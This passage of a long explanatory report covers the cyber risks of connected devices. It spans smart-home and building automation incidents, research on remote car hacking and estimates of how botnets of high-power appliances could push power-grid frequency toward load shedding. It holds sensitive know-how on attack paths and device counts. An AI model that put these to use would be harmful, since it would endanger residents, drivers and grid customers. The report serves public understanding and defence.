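The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with old components. It requires manufacturers to keep a list of the software in a product, fix its flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. A company selling a camera that contains Boa would become responsible for fixing Boa's flaws. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but the main duties start only on 11 December 2027, too late to have affected the botnets of 2026. Products already on sale when those duties start are mostly exempt from them, so the law will take years to affect most homes.

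The United States relies more on buyers. A 2020 law sets security standards for devices that the federal government buys, and the Federal Communications Commission has created a voluntary security label for manufacturers. The label may help a careful shopper compare two cameras, but it is unlikely to sway someone buying the cheapest streaming box, especially since an attack using the device mostly harms other people.

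Internet providers have had the quickest results. An attack in November 2016 knocked some 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline, but the company could repair its customers' routers soon afterwards because it controlled their updates. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, or almost 39,000. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the company had intervened, though they couldn't confirm it.

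Providers can also block traffic between infected devices and the servers that control them. Nokia reports that a Latin American provider began doing so on 7 May 2026 and immediately cut its outgoing attack traffic by about a terabit per second. Nokia sells a product for this purpose, and one provider's success doesn't show how well blocking would work elsewhere. The devices stay infected, so they can rejoin attacks as soon as the botnet's operator moves to an unblocked server.

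## What can be moved remotely in homes and buildings?

The cameras and routers that Mirai infected can move almost nothing, but homes and other buildings contain connected equipment that heats rooms, opens doors and runs fans. Most of this equipment has local limits, which are parts that restrict what a command can do regardless of who sends it. These limits generally prevent dangerous heat or movement, but they rarely keep a service such as heating or ventilation running after someone turns it off.

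### From heaters to fire doors

| Equipment | What a remote command can change | What a local limit usually prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling | Temperature setting, on or off | Overheating, through a thermal cut-out | A cold or very hot home |
| Boilers and water heaters | Water temperature, running times | Boiling or bursting, through a cut-out and relief valve | No hot water |
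| Ovens | Temperature, timer, sometimes start | Starting unattended, if someone must first enable remote start at the oven | Heating something left inside |
| Door locks | Locked or unlocked | Trapping people, through a key or inside handle | Letting a stranger in |
| Garage doors | Open or closed | Crushing, because the door reverses when it meets an obstacle | An open garage overnight |
| Lights | On, off, brightness | Little, though a circuit breaker still works | Dark stairs |
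| Blinds and shutters | Position | Overrunning, through stops at each end | Lost daylight or privacy |
| Robot vacuums | Start, route, camera | Falls and hard collisions, through sensors | Filming inside a home |
| Lifts | In or out of service, sometimes floor calls | Falling, or moving with open doors | A lift out of use |
| Ventilation | Fan speed, air flaps | Motor damage; a fire alarm may also override commands | Stale or unfiltered air |
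| Fire doors | Magnets that hold them open | Staying open in a power cut, because the doors then close themselves | Closed doors in a busy corridor |

Software can bypass some safety limits more easily than others. Springs close a lift's brakes when the electric current holding them open stops, so a power cut stops the lift instead of dropping it. A robot vacuum's drop sensor works only through the vacuum's own software, which an intruder might be able to replace.

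The built-in safeguards on locks and ovens are only partial. People can still open a remotely locked door with the key or the inside handle, but nothing on the door blocks a remote command to unlock it, because the lock is designed to accept one. A thermostat limits an oven's temperature, but ordinary cooking heat can still start a fire if someone has left a cardboard box inside.

A protective limit can sometimes cause harm itself. *Kotiautomaation kyberturvallisuusriskit sähköjärjestelmälle* (Repo, Seppälä and colleagues, 2025), a study by two Finnish universities, describes a house with 10 to 15 kilowatts of electric heating, an 11-kilowatt car charger and an 11-kilowatt water heater. The three rarely run at full power together, so main fuses that allow about 17 kilowatts are enough. If someone switched everything on at once, the load would be roughly twice that. The fuses would blow and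 protect the wiring, but the house would lose its heating and could freeze in winter.

### How many connected devices can act?

Market totals for connected devices are a poor guide to how many can do any of this. *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), by the market research company Transforma Insights, estimates that 21 billion devices were active at the end of 2025, almost 60% of them consumer devices. A competitor, IoT Analytics, estimates 21.1 billion and classes 45% as business connections. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) shows that the IoT Analytics total began as a forecast based on data for the first half of the year.

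Neither company separates devices that act from devices that only measure or display. The best hint of the split is Transforma's forecast of 48 billion devices by 2035. The largest groups include electronic shelf labels, which show prices in shops, and audio and video equipment such as televisions. Transforma expects building automation and building lighting to have more than 3 billion devices each.

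Those two building groups would make up at least an eighth of the 2035 total. If they had the same share in 2025, they included about 2.6 billion devices that year. This is a rough guide to the number of actuators, because building automation includes sensors and the two groups presumably leave out ovens and robot vacuums.

Household surveys also suggest that screens far outnumber actuators. In 2024, 70% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used some connected device, and 58% used a connected television, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025). Il Sole 24 Ore reports from the same survey that 14.2% used a connected system to manage home energy, 12.8% used smart appliances and 11.8% used home security devices. These last three shares can't be added, because one person may use all three.

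The energy category is also hard to interpret because it counts smart meters along with thermostats, lights and window blinds. *Smart Living in the Home*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), reports smart energy management among 28% of internet users, but someone whose only such device is a meter may have nothing in the home that a remote command could turn up or down.

The number of devices per home also depends on which devices are counted. *Average Household Faces 29 IoT Attacks Per Day* (2025), from the security company Bitdefender, gives an average of 22 connected devices per home. But the data behind it, described in Bitdefender's *The 2025 IoT Security Landscape Report* (2025), covers 58 million devices in 6.1 million homes, or fewer than ten per home. The higher figure may include phones and computers. The homes belong to customers of a security service, who probably own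 more gadgets than most people.

### What a maker's server can reach

Because a home router blocks most incoming connections, the manufacturer's server usually relays commands from an owner's phone to a heater or lock. The server has to authenticate the sender and also check that they are authorised to control that particular device. If it skips the second check, a customer with a valid login can control other customers' devices.

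A mistake of this kind at the drone maker DJI came to light in February 2026. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

The servers then accepted Azdoufal's login for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* reports. DroneDJ (2026) traces the problem to DJI's authorisation process, which granted him much broader permissions than he needed for his own machine. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reports that encryption was intact while floor plans and live video were open to him. Encryption didn't help because it protects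 messages in transit from outsiders, and Azdoufal was a genuine customer.

TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* says the owner gained control of the robot vacuums, while DroneDJ stresses access to their data. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) also lists remote control and says that DJI issued a fix, although TechRadar found the flaw only partly fixed at the time of its report. A small vacuum can do little physical damage, so the main harm was to privacy. The same mistake by a maker of heaters or door locks would be much more dangerous, and owners could not fix it themselves.

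Weaknesses in the devices themselves are common but harder to exploit on a large scale. Repo and colleagues tested 16 products from Finnish online shops, including heaters, thermostats, lamps and a coffee maker. For 14 of them, an intruder could get between the device and whatever it communicated with. One heater and the coffee maker accepted a forged certificate.

But the interception methods Repo and colleagues tested normally work only from inside the home network, so an intruder would have to get into every home separately. They conclude that weaknesses in central cloud services make large-scale effects possible, and that a poorly protected home device could give an intruder access to such a service.

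A compromised service can also change what happens in a home without sending an unusual command. Some heating systems use electricity prices from a cloud service to decide when to run. Repo and colleagues point out that reversing the price signal would make these systems run when power is expensive. The heaters would work normally, so the owner might not notice until the bill arrived.

### BACnet, KNX and Niagara

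Larger buildings often have a building management system, which coordinates fans, pumps, valves, boilers, chillers, lights and blinds. If the manager of an office block lowers the temperature setting for one floor, that floor's controller opens a chilled-water valve and speeds up a fan. The system may also run schedules for the whole building, so changing one entry can switch off the ventilation on every floor at 6 p.m.

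BACnet lets equipment from different makers exchange readings and commands. It covers heating, ventilation, lighting, security and lifts. A lift's brakes and door interlocks, however, work separately from the building's network. Like Modbus, traditional BACnet has no authentication, and the secure version of BACnet needs new network hardware, according to Umbelino.

KNX, which is popular in Europe, has no central controller. Each switch, sensor and actuator stores its own settings and exchanges messages with the others over shared wiring. If someone connects that wiring to the internet through an unprotected gateway, an outsider can send messages to every device on it. KNX has a secure version for internet connections, but Umbelino says installers often ignore it.

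Tridium's Niagara brings a building's separate systems together under one interface, so a single login can control far more than one BACnet device. Umbelino often finds the older version online with weak passwords. The newer version is more secure, but owners often leave its administrative pages poorly protected.

The number of public systems is uncertain for all three. Bitsight found about 90,000 addresses for Modbus and Niagara together, so an even split would give Niagara about 45,000. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reports more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems online, mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. One KNX system can contain hundreds of devices. If the average were 50, which is only a guess, 16,000 systems would contain 800,000 devices.

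BACnet and KNX exposure can move in opposite directions within a country. In Belgium, exposed BACnet addresses rose 80% from the first half of 2025 to the second, while KNX addresses fell by half. In Portugal, both rose, BACnet by 59% and KNX by 37%.

### Lappeenranta, 2016

In the autumn of 2016, two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, in eastern Finland, lost heating and hot water when internet traffic overwhelmed their controllers. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reports that the controllers kept restarting, so the heating never ran. Valtia, which managed the buildings, gave a different reason in The Register's *Finns chilling as DDoS knocks out building control system* (2016). It said that over 90% of its remote systems couldn't send alarms, and that they shut down for safety when this happens. Both explanations can be true, because a controller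 that keeps restarting can't send alarms reliably.

The loss of heating may have been an accident. Finland's communications regulator thought that criminals were using the controllers to attack a European network operator, and that the extra work overloaded the controllers. The Register relays a Finnish newspaper report that blamed the Mirai botnet. If that is right, the criminals were using the controllers only for their computing power and turned off the heating unintentionally.

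Reports differ on how long the buildings went without heat. Valtia's chief executive estimated that the attack lasted from late October to 3 November, and The Register reported more than a week. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) gives the dates as 3 to 4 November.

The difference matters because large buildings cool slowly. Suppose it is 20 degrees inside and 5 below zero outside, and the building loses 1% of the temperature gap every hour. The flats would still be at about 15 degrees after a day but would reach freezing point after a week. None of these reports mentions frozen pipes, so either the flats had another source of heat, such as electric heaters and cookers, or the heating was not off for a whole week.

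Valtia restored the heating by running systems manually and putting them behind firewalls. *Building Automation Systems* (McGowan, 2019) recounts that the attack had also cut off remote access, so staff had to inspect the buildings in person. According to Metropolitan.fi, maintenance workers didn't recognise the cause because they had little or no training in network attacks.

Intruders have also cut heating on purpose. Rodda and Mavroudis cite FrostyGoop, malware that disabled heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings in 2024 by sending Modbus commands.

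### A locked office building in Germany, 2021

In 2021 a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of KNX devices in an office building whose automation it had built. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that intruders got in through a connection open to the internet. They erased the functions of three quarters of the devices, then stopped the firm from reprogramming them by setting a password that KNX includes to prevent unauthorized changes.

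For several weeks staff switched the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. *House of Br1cks*, a set of slides by Eberstaller, one of the specialists who responded, adds that heating, ventilation and shutters stopped working. A dentist's equipment also failed because it had no compressed air.

The devices' manufacturers couldn't recover the password and recommended replacements costing more than $100,000. Specialists from Limes Security, an Austrian company, found the password in one device's memory. The intruders had used the same password on every device, and the engineering firm still had its programs, so the firm got the building working again within 30 minutes of entering the password. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different password.

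The intruders left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs, so their identity and motive are unknown. Limes heard of similar attacks elsewhere. At another European building, the owners thought the intruders had used a gateway that contractors installed during construction and forgot to remove.

The weakness is part of the KNX standard, so there is no software update for it. According to CISA, users often can't reset the password without entering the current one. Owners can protect a device by setting a password before an intruder does, but they must keep it safe, because losing it can lock them out just as the attack would.

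CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 15 July 2026, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4346* records. The listing shows that someone has used the flaw, but not how often. It also doesn't show whether the attacks continued without a break after 2021, though Inside Lighting takes it as confirmation that they never stopped.

### Hospitals and data centres

When a block of flats goes cold, its managers have hours or days to respond. Data centre managers have much less time if cooling fails, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If cooling stopped in a 1,000-cubic-metre room with 50 tonnes of equipment using 500 kilowatts, and only the air absorbed the heat, the room would warm by 10 degrees in about 24 seconds. If the equipment warmed at the same rate as the air, this would take about nine minutes. The time for a real room would probably fall between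 these two figures, and stored chilled water or spare cooling units could extend it.

Servers normally slow down or switch off before heat destroys them, so the likely result is a loss of service. Spare cooling units are little help if the compromised management system controls them too. Operators would then need a way to start them by hand within minutes, which is hard at an unstaffed site.

Backup power systems are another weak point. The battery-monitoring program that Umbelino includes in his count also sends computers the signal to shut down. A false message from a machine posing as the main monitor could shut them down while power and cooling still worked. The number of public addresses running this program in Germany rose 109% during 2025, from a low base. Frankfurt has a large concentration of data centres, but the count doesn't show how many of the addresses belong to data centres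 there.

In hospitals, the time available to respond depends on the room. Fans keep the air pressure in an isolation room slightly lower than in the corridor, so that air flows inwards when someone opens the door. When the fans stop, the pressure difference can disappear within seconds or minutes, and air from an infectious patient can drift out. An ordinary ward would take hours to become dangerously hot or cold. Refrigerated stock falls between the two, and the French blood banks had time to move some of theirs.

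Stephen Cobb, an independent risk researcher quoted in Dark Reading, names hospitals as possible targets for extortion through building systems. The KNX attacks documented in the article did not involve hospitals. A hospital would usually have maintenance staff on site who could run some fans by hand, but doing that for several weeks, as the German office did with its lights, would require staff day and night.

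## How much of a car can be controlled from a distance?

Most new cars have a built-in mobile connection that lets the maker's servers locate them, unlock them and often start their engines. Makers normally offer no remote command for steering, braking or accelerating. Researchers have gained access to those functions from outside the car on a few models, usually at close range. The best-documented long-range case is still a 2015 hack of a Jeep.

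### From the maker's server to the brakes

A command to unlock a car goes from the owner's app through the carmaker's server, much like a new thermostat setting, and then reaches the car's modem over the mobile network.

Inside the car, small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run the locks, engine, brakes and steering. They exchange short messages over shared wiring, usually a controller area network (CAN). Like Modbus, traditional CAN has no authentication, so the brake unit can't verify that a message came from the right sender. The main protection is a gateway, a computer between the modem and the internal networks. It should pass an unlock command to the doors and block any outside message meant for the brakes.

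Steering and brakes respond to electronic messages largely because driver-assistance features require it. A car that parks itself, for example, must be able to turn its own steering wheel. Each such feature gives an intruder on the car's internal network another actuator to control.

### The Jeep experiment

In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) took control of parts of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. The car's radio accepted connections from any device on the Sprint network, anywhere in the United States. The radio was also connected to both of the car's internal networks, one for equipment such as door locks and air conditioning and the other for the brakes, steering and engine. A separate chip handled messages between the radio and these networks, but it accepted new software without checking that it came from the maker.

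Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible* describes a road test in which the two researchers cut the Jeep's transmission and later disabled its brakes, after which it ended up in a ditch.

They had less control than this suggests. Cutting the engine, disabling the brakes and turning the wheel depended on messages meant for mechanics, which most ECUs ignore above 5 to 10 miles per hour. The Jeep also resisted false braking messages by switching off automatic collision braking when its brake unit received contradictory instructions. A Toyota Prius the pair had tested earlier acted on whichever message arrived more often. The Jeep wasn't a typical car, since they had compared many models and chosen it as one of the easiest targets.

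To estimate how many vehicles had the same weakness, Valasek and Miller used ecologists' method for counting animals. In one scan they found 2,695 vehicles, with only 21 duplicates, and few duplicates imply a large population. The method gave an estimate of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles, but Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million. One likely reason for the gap is that heavily used cars are online more often, which produces extra duplicates and lowers the estimate.

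*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), Fiat Chrysler's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes two repairs. The mobile carrier closed the long-range route for every car at once on 22 July 2015. Fixing the cars' own software took much longer because owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. About three quarters of the vehicles had the fix by April 2016 and nearly 99% by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

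The company never conceded that the weakness was a legal defect, and it said that exploiting it required physical access to a vehicle. The researchers did need physical access to develop the attack, and bought a Jeep to do so, but the finished attack required no physical access to the target vehicle.

### The owner's commands in someone else's hands

In most later research on long-range attacks, researchers got in through carmakers' websites and could control only what an owner's app can. *Hacking Kia* describes flaws that Curry and other researchers discovered in June 2024. The flaws let anyone who knew a Kia's licence plate take control of its remote functions in about 30 seconds, even if the owner had no active subscription. Depending on the model, an attacker could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop the engine, sound the horn and view its cameras.

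On Curry's list of American models, only about a third of the 2019 versions could be unlocked remotely, compared with all the 2023 versions. Kia fixed the flaws and told the researchers that nobody had misused them.

Curry and Shubham Shah tested Subaru's customer app and found no vulnerabilities, so they looked for websites that its employees used. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes how they took over an employee's account in November 2024, which let them locate, unlock, start and stop practically any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They tried it on a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the vulnerability within 24 hours, and the researchers published their findings in January 2025.

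Curry thinks such systems are hard to secure because broad access is part of ordinary work. An employee in Texas can look up a customer in California without setting off an alarm. Dealers have similar access. According to InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, a researcher created a national administrator account in another carmaker's dealer system in 2025 and could reassign cars to new owners. Slashdot's *Security Flaws In Carmaker's Web Portal Let a Hacker Remotely Unlock Cars* reports that the account covered more than 1,000 American dealers.

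The newest finding was published on 7 November 2026, according to Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık*, and concerns two carmakers that the researchers agreed not to name. Shah and Curry reached servers that managed customer logins for both companies, where the administrator's password was still "admin", according to Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*. They unlocked, started and stopped one car while its owner stood beside it, to confirm that the car carried out the commands and the server hadn't merely accepted them. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the affected cars were in the United States, Canada and Australia. Both companies fixed the problem in about two hours.

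A growing share of reported car vulnerabilities is in apps, websites and cloud systems. Chip's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes a Swedish study of 413 vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024, in which that share was nearly three times what it had been a decade earlier. Some of the increase may come from researchers testing these systems more, since they can test a website without buying a car.

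None of these commands lets a stranger drive a car away remotely, and most cars won't move without a key or an authorised phone inside. But a remotely started engine can fill a closed garage with carbon monoxide, and an unlocked car is easier to rob.

### Steering and brakes at close range

In 2025, the security company PCAutomotive reached the steering and brakes of a 2020 Nissan Leaf. The attack started within radio range and needed the driver to open the car's connection settings, according to Jeffrey in *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*. One flaw was poor filtering between internal networks, so the separation missing from the Jeep was still weak in a car built years later.

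Jeffrey considers remote driving almost useless to an attacker who can't see the road. That is a good argument against trying to drive a hacked car somewhere, but the attacker could still cause a crash with a single sudden turn in traffic.

The same research group gained less control over a Volkswagen ID.4. They could turn up the heating, operate the wipers and sunroof, and record conversations, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. Volkswagen denied any risk to safety and took 18 months to start issuing a fix.

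Equipment added after a car leaves the factory can bypass the maker's protections. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, studied alarms that dealers connect to a car's locks and ignition, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Car Anti-Theft Device*, relays the finding that anyone within Bluetooth range could unlock such a car or stop it from starting. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* puts the number of these cars at 2.2 million or more and says the alarm company released a patch on 20 July 2026.

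| Research | Way in | What researchers could control | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | Mobile network | Transmission; engine, brakes and steering only at low speed | 1.4 million recalled |
| Kia, 2024 | Maker's web services | Locks, engine start, horn, some cameras | Most recent American models |
| Subaru, 2024 | Staff website | Locks, engine start | Connected cars in three countries |
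| Unnamed maker, 2025 | Dealer website | App functions, such as unlocking | Number not published |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Close-range radio | Steering, brakes, wipers, mirrors | One model |
| Two unnamed makers, 2026 | Login servers | Locks, engine start | Connected cars in three countries |
| Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | Bluetooth | Heating, wipers, sunroof | Hundreds of thousands due an update |
| Dealer-fitted alarms, 2026 | Bluetooth | Locks, ignition | At least 2.2 million |

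### Why software updates reach furthest

An over-the-air update can give a maker more control than any command in the owner's app, because it replaces the software that controls the car. If the maker can update the brake unit remotely, it could change how the brakes respond to the pedal. It can also send the same update to every car of a model. Some makers, however, update only the screen and navigation this way.

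Carmakers digitally sign each update with a secret key, and the car installs the update only if it can verify the signature with a public key stored in the car. Someone who intercepts an update can't alter it without invalidating the signature. Someone who breaks into an ordinary company website can't issue an update either, unless that website has access to the signing system.

A signature shows where software came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software is safe. If intruders take over the systems that build and sign updates, or a government orders the maker to sign a harmful update, the car will accept that update as genuine. A maker can lower the risk from intruders by keeping the signing key offline, requiring several employees to approve each release, and sending each release to a few cars first. These measures help much less against a government order, because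 the same employees may have to obey it. An owner would then need a separate way to inspect or refuse updates.

Mechanical parts limit the damage to some extent. Most cars have a shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels and a hydraulic link from the pedal to the brakes. But a physical link doesn't always keep a function working. The Jeep's hydraulic brakes failed when the researchers sent it a command meant for maintenance.

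### The Norwegian bus tests

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested this risk on a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the tests took place inside a mountain, which isolated the buses from outside signals. The buses' cameras had no internet connection. However, Yutong had access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics, and this access could "in theory" be exploited to affect the bus.

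According to ScandAsia, Yutong had access to the bus's battery and power systems, which could give it a way to stop the bus. The VDL bus had no remote updates, and technicians had to connect to it physically. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

Press reports went further than Ruter did. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test of the buses had shown the maker "could remotely turn them off". Ruter described a possible use of legitimate access and found no sign of anyone doing this. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), Ruter also noted that the connection was barely integrated with the rest of the bus, whereas a secret means of shutting buses down would probably be better hidden. OECD's *Security Flaw in Chinese-Made Electric Buses Raises Remote Control Risks in Norway* (2025) lists the case as a hazard without actual harm.

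Yutong replied that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company also said updates need the operator's approval and cover only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Even if the first claim is true, it doesn't answer Ruter's concern, because cutting the power can stop a bus without any command to its brakes. The second claim would answer it if the bus itself enforced those limits, but if they are only company policy, Yutong could change them or be pressured to.

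Ruter's remedy doesn't depend on settling this, because each bus has a single access point to its critical functions, so the operator can cut the connection or hold back updates until it has inspected them. Ruter also planned stricter requirements for future purchases, and the Danish operator Movia began to review its own risk assessments, according to Nordisk Bil. By February 2026, RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, was treating remote updates to vehicles in general as a national security issue.

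### What the rules require

Two United Nations regulations, drawn up through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), cover vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. Regulation 155 requires a maker to run an audited cybersecurity programme that assesses risks to the car and its servers, monitors for attacks and responds to them. Regulation 156 requires the maker to protect updates against tampering, keep records of software versions and show that updates install safely. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or a safe state. The EU has applied both regulations to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

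These rules should make weak passwords and unsigned software less common, but they rely on the maker being trustworthy. If a government forced a maker to sign an update, that update could pass every technical check. The United States hasn't adopted the two regulations. Instead, in January 2025 it issued a rule that bars certain connected-car software with ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule covers passenger cars but not city buses.

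### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis accept more remote instructions than ordinary cars. At Waymo, the largest American operator, staff can respond when a car requests help with a confusing scene, and they can suggest a path, but the car does its own steering and braking. The company can also tell many cars at once to pull over.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. The surge in requests caused delays, and cars stood still at junctions. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over. An intruder able to send that instruction could presumably block streets across a city without steering the cars directly.

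### Attacks outside research

No remote attack outside research is publicly known to have steered, braked or accelerated a vehicle. When NHTSA, the US regulator, opened its 2015 inquiry into the Jeep recall, it recorded no crashes or injuries. Attackers apparently didn't exploit the Kia and Subaru flaws either, though a carmaker can only check the logs it has kept.

Outages have kept cars from starting. Intoxalock makes breath-test devices that American courts order for people convicted of drunk driving. On 14 March 2026, attackers overloaded its servers, and the company took some systems offline until 22 March, according to Pplware's *Milhares de carros ficaram parados devido a um simples ataque cibernético*. The devices need recalibration every two or three months, and cars whose devices missed it would not start. This affected thousands of drivers, although the attackers sent no command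 to any car.

Hundreds of Porsches in Russia failed in a similar way in late 2025. Their anti-theft system locks the engine when it loses a regular signal from outside, according to Tech Digest's *Porsche Panic* (2025). Nobody has established whether the cause was sabotage, a fault or a deliberate shutdown. Porsche had already ended its service in Russia, and dealers got cars running again by resetting or disconnecting the anti-theft unit by hand.

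## Could many household devices together disturb a power grid?

A power grid supplies millions of heaters. Switching on one makes no measurable difference, but an attacker who switched on enough of them at once could raise demand faster than power stations can respond. Simulations suggest that this could force operators to cut off some customers, but that a total blackout would be much harder to cause.

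### Why the frequency moves

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must generate as much as customers use from one second to the next. Most large stations use heavy spinning generators that turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

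Running too far from the normal frequency can damage a generator, so a protective relay disconnects it first. If demand already exceeds supply, losing a generator makes the shortage worse, and others may disconnect within seconds.

A short formula gives the speed at which the frequency starts to change:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand just after the disturbance, so it is negative when demand is higher. S is the combined rating of the running generators in gigavolt-amperes, which are roughly equivalent here to gigawatts (GW). H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the generators could deliver their full rated power from their rotation alone.

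Suppose a continental grid has generators rated at 400 GW in total and an inertia constant of 5 seconds. If demand jumps by 3 GW, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 5 × 400), or 0.0375 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would take about 27 seconds to drop from 50 hertz to 49, the level at which continental Europe starts cutting off customers automatically. On a grid a tenth of the size, the same jump in demand would cause that drop in less than 3 seconds.

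The two grid values are assumptions, but they fit a real event. *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the failure of a link that was exporting 1 GW from France to Britain. The frequency on the continent rose by 0.010 to 0.017 hertz per second and settled 0.043 hertz higher. With the assumed values, the formula gives a rise of 0.0125 hertz per second.

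Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and have no spinning mass, so they normally add no inertia. In an earlier report, ENTSO-E did not consider lower inertia critical for a 3 GW loss as long as the continental grid stays in one piece. It was more concerned about a split like the one on 4 November 2006, because each part must then rely on its own generators.

### Reserves, and cutting customers off

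Grid operators pay some power stations, batteries and large customers to keep reserves ready. Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) describes several layers of reserves. Frequency containment reserves automatically stop the frequency from falling further. Restoration reserves then bring it back to normal, some automatically and others on an operator's instruction within 15 minutes. Some motors also help a little, because they slow down and draw less power when the frequency drops.

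Continental Europe has traditionally kept enough containment reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW of either supply or demand. ENTSO-E's *All Continental Europe TSOs' proposal for assumptions and methodology* (2025) describes this "reference incident" as the worst combination of outages that operators expect. In December 2025, operators added a new method to their common agreement. They start with a reserve of 3 GW, test it in a simulation, and add 100 megawatts (MW) at a time until they expect the reserve to fall short no more than once in 20 years.

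According to ENTSO-E, the old amount had proven sufficient. But that experience comes from power station failures and market changes, so it can't show how often somebody will attack the demand side.

A jump in demand of more than 3 GW wouldn't automatically cause a blackout. The frequency would fall further than planned, and if it fell far enough, relays would disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a process called under-frequency load shedding. Texas's rules disconnect 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz, a total of 15% at 58.9 and a total of 25% at 58.3, but spare hospitals.

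The grid's frequency isn't always exactly 50 hertz. In continental Europe, it was off by more than 0.05 hertz for 13,922 minutes in 2025, or about 2.6% of the year, according to ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026). This was within the target of 15,000 minutes. An attacker could wait for such a moment, but would start only about a twentieth of the way to 49 hertz.

### How many devices make 3 gigawatts?

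A million 3-kilowatt heaters together draw 3 GW. The Mirai botnet had about 600,000 devices at its peak, but most were small electronics. If each used 5 watts, switching them all off would have removed 3 MW, a thousandth of the loss that grid operators in continental Europe plan for. The number of devices in a botnet is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a grid unless their power is also known.

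| Device | Assumed change in power | Number needed for 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or router | 5 watts | 600 million |
| Air conditioner | 1 kilowatt | 3 million |
| Electric heater | 3 kilowatts | 1 million |
| Electric water heater | 5 kilowatts | 600,000 |
| Home solar inverter in full sun | 5 kilowatts | 600,000 |
| Home battery, from discharging to charging | 10 kilowatts | 300,000 |
| Home car charger | 11 kilowatts | About 273,000 |
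| Fast public charger | 150 kilowatts | 20,000 |
| Large data centre | 100 megawatts | 30 |

These are minimum numbers. A heater that is already running can't add to demand, and a water heater whose tank is hot will switch itself straight off again. If half of all heaters were on when the attack began, the attacker would need to control two million to add 3 GW. The attacker could instead remove 3 GW by switching the same two million off.

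The devices also have to be on the same grid and act at nearly the same time. The devices Mirai infected were spread around the world. If a million heaters came on evenly over 15 minutes, demand would rise by only 200 MW a minute, which would give the slower reserves time to take over.

### The prediction of 2018

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated what a botnet of high-power appliances could do to a grid. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances, and that each air conditioner drew 1 kilowatt and each water heater 5 kilowatts.

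The researchers studied frequency on a standard test grid with only nine connection points and 315 MW of demand, because they knew of no realistic large model open to academics. When demand rose by about 30%, all the generators disconnected and the grid shut down in less than 10 seconds. That increase would take 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. A smaller botnet could interrupt the restart after a blackout, when operators bring the grid back in separate pieces with little inertia.

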